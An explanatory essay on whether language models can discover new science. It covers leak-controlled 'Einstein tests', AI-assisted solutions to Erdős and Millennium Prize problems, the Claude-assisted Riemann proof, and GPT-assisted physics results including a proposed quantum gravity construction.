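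In the full study, one language model rewrote the summaries of 1,214 papers as problem statements that left out the solutions. Another model proposed a method for each problem and revised it until two critic models accepted it. More than 70% of the proposals counted as feasible and complete, but fewer than 19% matched the paper's method. The models did badly when the solution required an analogy from another field, which is a bad sign for a test of whether a model could arrive at relativity.

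Mishra and colleagues take the low match rate as evidence that the models solved problems instead of recalling answers. In a blind comparison on newer papers, 20 researchers also judged the models' proposals to be better solutions than the published methods in 73.5% of the cases where they had a preference. But nobody tested the proposals, so they may not work, whereas the published methods had at least been through experiments. A model that had seen the solutions also wrote the problem statements, so the hardest part of the research, working out what the problem was, may already have been done.

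*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures the effect of a disguise more directly. In three historical cases and two invented ones, a language model with 20 billion parameters had to choose which of two explanations reinterpreted the evidence, as Einstein's theory did for results that Hendrik Lorentz explained with the ether. When the descriptions used the real names, the model chose correctly in 87% of trials. When the experimenters replaced every name with a meaningless one, it chose correctly in 48%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

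The model got relativity right every time, because the expression 1/√(1 − v²) identifies the theory whatever the letters stand for. In the other four cases, it was right in only about 35% of the disguised trials.

Recall isn't the whole explanation, though, because the model's score also fell from 83% with names to 25% without them on the invented cases, which have no history to remember. Names also carry meaning, so a thorough disguise removes information that a scientist would have had. The experiment used one fairly small model and only 12 trials for each case. Still, the model only had to choose between two explanations. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains that Zahavy accepts that language models can do this, and denies only that they can do the harder task of inventing an explanation that nobody has put into words.

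### What a pass or a failure would be worth

Bayes' theorem can again put rough numbers on this. H is the hypothesis that the methods behind past progress lead to theoretical understanding, with a prior probability of 30%. As before, the likelihoods are invented for illustration.

| Result of an Einstein test | If H is true | If H is false | New probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small model fails | 0.998 | 0.999 | 30% |
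| A large model fails | 0.9 | 0.999 | 28% |
| A large model fails at an easier discovery | 0.5 | 0.999 | 18% |
| A large model passes, with almost no risk of a leak | 0.1 | 0.001 | 98% |
| A large model passes, with a 5% risk of a leak | 0.145 | 0.05 | 55% |

Failure by a model like GPT-1900 is no evidence either way, because everyone expected it to fail. If a large model succeeded, that would be extremely strong evidence if its training texts contained no later physics, but even a modest risk that some had leaked in would make that evidence much weaker. Larger models need more text and memorize more of it, so this risk will probably grow as models become capable enough to have a chance of succeeding.

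An easier discovery would make failure more informative. The best candidates are discoveries that several people made independently, which shows that able scientists of the time could reach them. Werner Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger, for example, arrived at two forms of quantum mechanics in 1925 and 1926. A cutoff at the start of 1925 would also allow much more training text than one in 1905.

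*Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) reports a much smaller experiment on whether small language models could discover zero after training on arithmetic that excluded it. They could not, even if they had first been trained on ordinary language. They improved a lot after tens or hundreds of examples with zero, and models trained on language beforehand needed about half as many. This improvement doesn't count as discovery because the models were shown zero, but the experiment is small enough for researchers to control everything the models see.

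Researchers could also add two controls to the test. The first is a modern twin, a model of the same size and design trained on modern text, which Levine and colleagues already use for other purposes. If the twin was trained on text about relativity and still can't calculate with it, the old-text model's failure shows only that models of that size are too weak. For the second, the experimenter would falsely tell the model that aluminium falls 1% more slowly than lead in a vacuum. If that were true, the accelerating box would no longer reproduce the effects of gravity, so a model that outputs Einstein's principle anyway is probably repeating its training text.

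Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested in 2025 testing a current model instead, on a recent discovery it shouldn't know about yet. This needs no old books, and the model can be as capable as any. But the testers would have to act before the discovery reached the next model's training data, and choose it before anyone could be sure it was important or even correct.

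## Have AI systems created new theories in mathematics or physics?

If nobody has answered a question, its answer can't be in the training data. In 2026 language models answered many such questions, including some of the most famous in mathematics. But solving a problem someone else has stated is different from finding a new law, and both are different from building a new framework of ideas. Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries into roughly these three categories.

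| Category | What is new | Human examples | AI examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A solution or capability | Transistors | Predictions of protein shapes and weather |
| B | An equation or law | Kepler's laws, the Standard Model of particle physics | Formulas for dark matter and particle scattering |
| C | A principle or mathematical framework | Calculus, general relativity | ? |

They also apply the categories to formulas for π. Two such formulas from the seventeenth century are

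π = 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 + … and 4/π = 1 + 1² / (2 + 3² / (2 + 5² / (2 + …))).

Each formula counts as a Category A discovery. The two look unrelated, but both give 2.667 for π after two terms and 3.467 after three. The general theory of continued fractions (fractions within fractions) explains why they agree, so it belongs in Category B. Shalyt and colleagues put a recent framework, conservative matrix fields, in Category C because it unifies many more formulas of this kind.

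The question mark in the table reflects a very high standard. A system that produced something like the Standard Model, a theory from which an enormous number of facts follow, would only be in Category B. Shalyt and colleagues also published their table in July 2026, before the largest results.

### Erdős's problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than 1,000 problems, many of them still open. In November 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) reports that the model had found existing solutions on the internet that nobody had noticed. Ten days later, the company Harmonic announced that its model Aristotle had proved problem 124 in six hours, and a proof-checking program confirmed the proof.

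That proof was new, but it needed very little. The problem starts with some whole numbers d, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to 1 or more. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. List all their powers in order, with a 1 for each of the three:

1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, …

Brown's criterion guarantees that we can make every sufficiently large number by adding entries from this list, using each at most once, if no entry exceeds the sum of all earlier entries by more than 1. For example, the entries before 27 add up to 42, so 27 meets this condition. In general, the powers of d that are smaller than an entry x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding these lower bounds for d = 3, 4 and 7 gives x − 1, so the earlier entries add up to at least x − 1, as the criterion requires.

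The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Spektrum, explained that Erdős had left out a condition in two of the three papers where he discussed the problem, and experts had overlooked how easy this made it. The harder version leaves out the 1s, so we can't make 5 or 6, and Brown's criterion no longer applies. Aristotle had solved only the easy version, using an existing theory.

Later results were more substantial. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind system solved nine of Erdős's problems, two of which had been open for 56 years. The system wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

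An internal OpenAI model also disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points, for example, can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles with a common side. Erdős conjectured that, for large n, the maximum number of such pairs grows more slowly than n^(1 + δ) for any positive δ. Shalyt and colleagues note that the model's disproof combined techniques from two fields of mathematics. This is stronger evidence of a new idea, because combining two fields requires seeing that a method from one applies to the other. But Erdős had chosen the question, and both fields already existed.

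### Three Millennium Prize problems

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven famous problems. Between September and November 2026, AI companies or their employees claimed to have solved two of these and part of a third.

| Problem | Announcement | Formal check | Still in doubt in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI, 8 September | A proof in Lean | Whether the paper contains the same proof; who found the method |
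| Yang–Mills | OpenAI, 26 October | A proof in Lean for part of the problem | Whether this is the kind of existence the prize requires; the rest of the problem |
| Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge with Claude, 20 November | A proof in Lean, independently confirmed | Why the proof works; the prize |

The prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, asks roughly whether a smooth flow stays smooth forever or can break down. OpenAI released a paper and a Lean proof for this problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the paper and the Lean proof don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows, but people still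 have to check that the conclusion is the one they wanted and that the written explanation matches it.

It's also unclear who had the main idea. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), OpenAI took up the problem after hearing that other researchers were close to solving it, and reportedly used 10,000 AI agents. One of those researchers, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, says OpenAI used the same approach that he and Alpöge had been pursuing with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Others accuse OpenAI of using unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its tools, which OpenAI denies. If the approach came from Buckmaster and Alpöge, the models carried out a very difficult proof but did not devise its strategy.

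On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes claim. TNW reports that many came with Lean proofs and that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the others. But nobody can judge how good the model is without knowing how many problems it tried. Solving 722 out of 1,000 would be a 72% success rate, but solving 722 out of 100,000 would be 0.7%. Marcus made the same complaint about earlier results from GPT-6 Astra in *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics*, calling them "a numerator without a denominator". He also reports that Alpöge reproduced half of those results within 24 hours using a model that was already public, so picking problems that AI could solve may have been a large part of that earlier achievement.

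The same day, OpenAI announced a proof of the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Both concern a function whose zeros determine how accurately we can estimate the number of primes up to x. If no zero has a real part above σ, the error is at most about x^σ, apart from a slowly growing factor. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is that this holds for some σ below 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that it holds for σ = 1/2. There are about 2 × 10¹⁸ primes up to 10²⁰. With σ = 0.9, the estimate could be off by about 10¹⁸, nearly half the total, but with σ = 1/2 it could be off by only about 10¹⁰.

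### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, releasing about 17 million lines of Lean code and a short note. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises his account of months of work with Claude. One step of the proof uses a chain of *theta lifts*, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another, and Claude suggested the chain's length. Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and that he has only a limited command of some of the mathematics.

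The next day, two organisations that support Lean and its main mathematical library confirmed that the code states the classical Riemann hypothesis correctly and proves it. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that separate programs compared the statement with the library's own version and rechecked the proof. The organisations' certificate doesn't mention the more general hypothesis that Alpöge also claims to have proved. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award its prize, which requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance.

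This is very strong evidence that the proof is correct, but James Maynard of the University of Oxford says that no human yet fully understands it. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that the number theorist Brian Conrad criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof he didn't fully understand. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read the code. But Lean proofs spell out routine steps that mathematicians skip, so we can't tell from the code's length how many ideas the proof contains.

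### Do such proofs need new ideas?

Mathematicians have sometimes had to build a framework to solve a stated problem. Évariste Galois helped create group theory, which physicists now use to describe symmetry, by working out which polynomial equations can be solved using arithmetic and roots. If no known method could prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, its proof probably also contains something new. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford thought he would never see even the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis proved. He calls the full result "several orders of magnitude more shocking" in the Hindustan Times article *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*.

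However, a problem can also stay open because solving it takes too much work. Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between subatomic particles, may be an example. The first half of the prize problem asks for a rigorous proof that the theory exists mathematically. OpenAI's proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, says that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. He doubts that the second half, about the masses of the particles the theory predicts, will be solved as easily, because nobody has laid similar groundwork for it.

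A committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI was satisfied that the Lean proof addresses the existence question. The physicist and mathematician Peter Woit disagrees in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026). He points out that the official problem excludes existence proofs by *compactness* unless they also establish further properties of the theory. The numbers 0.9, 0.1, 0.99, 0.01, 0.999, 0.001 and so on give a simple example of compactness. They all lie between 0 and 1, which guarantees that some selection of them approaches a limit. But one selection approaches 1 and another approaches 0, so we can know that a limit exists and still know little about it. Other experts can check Woit's objection against the official wording. Woit also says in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026) that OpenAI's material on this and related theories contains few new ideas.

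Shalyt and colleagues argue that AI can find novel ideas by searching widely enough, and that the hard part is judging which of them are worth years of work. The best physicists do this by a "gut feeling" that they rarely write down, so a model has little to learn it from. For every Millennium Prize problem, experts have already made this judgement and stated exactly what would count as an answer. Lean can't supply the judgement either, because it checks whether a conclusion follows from given axioms, not whether the axioms need replacing. Marcus reports that in a July 2026 lecture Tao drew a similar distinction between solving open problems and building theory.

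Both sides could be right, since a proof may contain an important new idea without being a framework. The best test is whether people can use the idea elsewhere. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, as saying that a proof that is both correct and understood would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics.

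This has already happened on a smaller scale with the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when a transformation built from polynomials can be reversed. Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample that nobody could explain at first. According to Shalyt and colleagues, people then worked out in geometric terms why it works and generalised it. Until somebody explains and generalises the Riemann proof, we won't know whether Claude and Alpöge have produced the beginnings of a theory or an extremely long argument with no use beyond this problem.

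### One physics formula, step by step

Language models can now do many of the calculations that physicists need. Sky News Arabia reports that an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems in classical physics, quantum mechanics and cosmology. Where its answers differed from the experts' solutions, the researchers sometimes found that the experts were wrong. This is excellent evidence that models can use existing theories, and the FrontierMath scores are similar evidence in mathematics. But people wrote the problems, and the physicist Suvrat Raju says current models lack "scientific taste", the ability to choose a question worth studying.

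A result about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, shows more clearly how people and models can divide the work. Physicists use a number called a *scattering amplitude* to calculate how likely a collision is to have a particular outcome. Each gluon's spin points either along its direction of motion (plus) or against it (minus). According to textbooks, the amplitude is zero in the simplest approximation if all but one of the gluons are plus. Andrew Strominger of Harvard and three other physicists used OpenAI's models to help them study exceptions to this rule. The following rough account of their work is based partly on Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026).

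| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Chose the problem and saw that the textbook rule has exceptions when the gluons' momenta line up in special ways | The physicists |
| Calculated the amplitudes for up to six gluons, which gave long and messy formulas | The physicists |
| Simplified these and proposed a short formula for any number of gluons | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Proved the formula, after running for 12 hours | An internal OpenAI model |
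| Took the proof apart, checked it by hand for a week and wrote the paper | The physicists |

The calculations in the second step grow rapidly with the number of gluons. An ordinary collision involving six gluons in total requires adding up 220 diagrams, and one with seven requires 2,485. A formula for any number of gluons therefore replaces an endless series of ever longer calculations.

The proof was essential because patterns in the first few cases can mislead. For example, straight lines joining every pair of points on a circle divide its interior into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points. Six points give at most 31 regions, not the 32 expected from doubling.

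The physicists contributed the theoretical idea that the textbook rule has exceptions, and the idea that one short formula covers all of them came from GPT-5.2 Pro. The second idea resembles Kepler's discovery of a law in a table of planetary data, and it belongs in Category B. It didn't change the theory of gluons from which all the amplitudes follow. In 1986, Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor made the same kind of guess for a different arrangement of gluons, and others later proved it. Strominger says his group might have found the trick the next day or might never have found it.

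GPT may have taken a bolder step in a related result on gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. *Doing Vibe Physics*, Web Directions' notes on an interview with OpenAI's Alex Lupsasca, one of the four physicists, says that GPT surprised the researchers by applying a known theorem about branching networks. If so, GPT transferred an idea from one field to another, much as in the disproof of Erdős's conjecture about distances.

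Woit's *AI and Chiral Fermions* (2026) quotes the physicist Nathaniel Craig's unusually clear account of his work with GPT-6 Astra. The problem was to define certain particles of the Standard Model on a grid of points instead of in continuous space. Craig proposed a way to extend Martin Lüscher's 1998 method. He revised the plan several times with Astra and outside experts, and Astra then led the proof. Woit is generally very critical of OpenAI, but he finds this result interesting and compares Astra's role to that of a collaborating mathematician.

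### A quantum theory of gravity?

The most ambitious claim came on 25 November from Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford who also works for OpenAI. Physicists have no accepted theory that combines general relativity with quantum mechanics. When they treat gravity as small ripples on a fixed background, their calculations produce infinities that the usual methods can't remove.

Chandrasekaran (2026), in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, starts instead from a *causal diamond*, the region that signals from one event can reach and from which signals can still reach a later event. Light rays form its boundary. His construction has three main steps:

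1. He solves the equations that restrict what gravity can do on this boundary, which leaves a smaller set of independent quantities.
2. He replaces the classical relations between these quantities with quantum ones.
3. He joins neighbouring regions by adding up the contributions of all possible states on the boundary they share.

As a check, he calculates the amplitude for a pair of gravitons to appear and disappear. The result is finite, but it becomes infinite if we first expand in powers of Newton's constant G. A much simpler formula shows how an expansion can introduce an infinity. The area under the curve 1 / [x(1 + Gx)] from x = 1 onwards is ln(1 + 1/G), which is about 4.6 when G is 0.01. If we expand the formula for the curve in powers of G before calculating the area, the first term is 1/x, and the area under it is infinite.

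Chandrasekaran also reports that his construction leads to Einstein's equations at low energies and to the accepted formula for the entropy of a black hole, S = A / (4Għ), where A is the area of its horizon and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. He also obtains a known correction to that formula. The construction could have failed these checks, so passing them is some evidence in its favor. But he knew the answers in advance, as do the designers of programs that rediscover laws.

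He writes in his acknowledgements that "several of the calculations and proofs" came from months of back-and-forth work with GPT-6 Astra, which used about 400 million tokens, but he doesn't specify which ones. According to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026), in an earlier project on black holes he chose the question, set the physical assumptions and judged whether the answers mattered, while the agents calculated, tried other approaches and reviewed arguments. If he worked the same way here, the central ideas are his. The paper also draws on many existing ideas, such as describing a region by data on its light rays. Even if the theory were right, it would be weak evidence that Astra can create theories.

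Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London says the paper doesn't come close to a quantum theory of gravity and solves none of the serious problems, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*. He also had Claude review it, and Claude listed more than ten faults. Claude's list needs checking as much as Astra's proofs do, and Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* points out that Oppenheim supports a rival theory. But he had good reason to be wary, having shown in *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025) that an earlier physics paper based on an idea from GPT-5 addressed a question physicists had answered 35 years before.

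Woit dismisses Chandrasekaran's paper as worthless and a publicity stunt for OpenAI. He says he has seen thousands of papers with similar claims about quantum gravity and that none held up. This is a good reason to expect the paper to fail, but it doesn't identify an error. The Russian technology site iXBT reports a more specific criticism. It says Chandrasekaran assumes as an axiom that his results don't depend on the choice of coordinates, without proving that a consistent theory can meet all his conditions. General relativity requires this independence, so a theory without it would not be a quantum version of Einstein's. Xataka adds that the paper covers only empty space, that one important step is a plausible argument rather than a proof, and that the work hasn't been checked in Lean.

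### What a proof can't settle

If Chandrasekaran or somebody else closed all these gaps and Lean confirmed every step, that would show that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. This is all a mathematical claim needs, but it wouldn't show that gravity in our universe satisfies the assumptions. Soldner and Einstein used different assumptions to calculate how much the Sun bends starlight, and Einstein's final angle was about twice Soldner's. Checking the mathematics couldn't have shown which angle was right, so astronomers had to photograph stars near the Sun during the eclipse of 1919.

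Observation can also come long before proof. Physicists trusted Yang–Mills theory for decades because its predictions agreed with experiments, and Witten doesn't expect OpenAI's existence proof to change how they work.

Observations that could test theories of quantum gravity are very hard to get. Physicists derive a black hole's entropy together with its temperature, and a black hole as heavy as the Sun should be only about 0.00000006 degrees above absolute zero. The radiation that fills space is much warmer, at 2.7 degrees, so it would drown out the black hole's faint glow. Many theories of quantum gravity give the same entropy formula, so even a direct test of it would not tell us which of them is right.

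A physicist who helps train AI models writes in Science 2.0 that a numerical prediction of a new phenomenon would be convincing if the developers published it, with its uncertainty, before anyone had the data, and independent experimenters then confirmed it. If a result was already known, she would first ask about leaks and discarded attempts. Chandrasekaran's paper makes no prediction that anyone can currently test.
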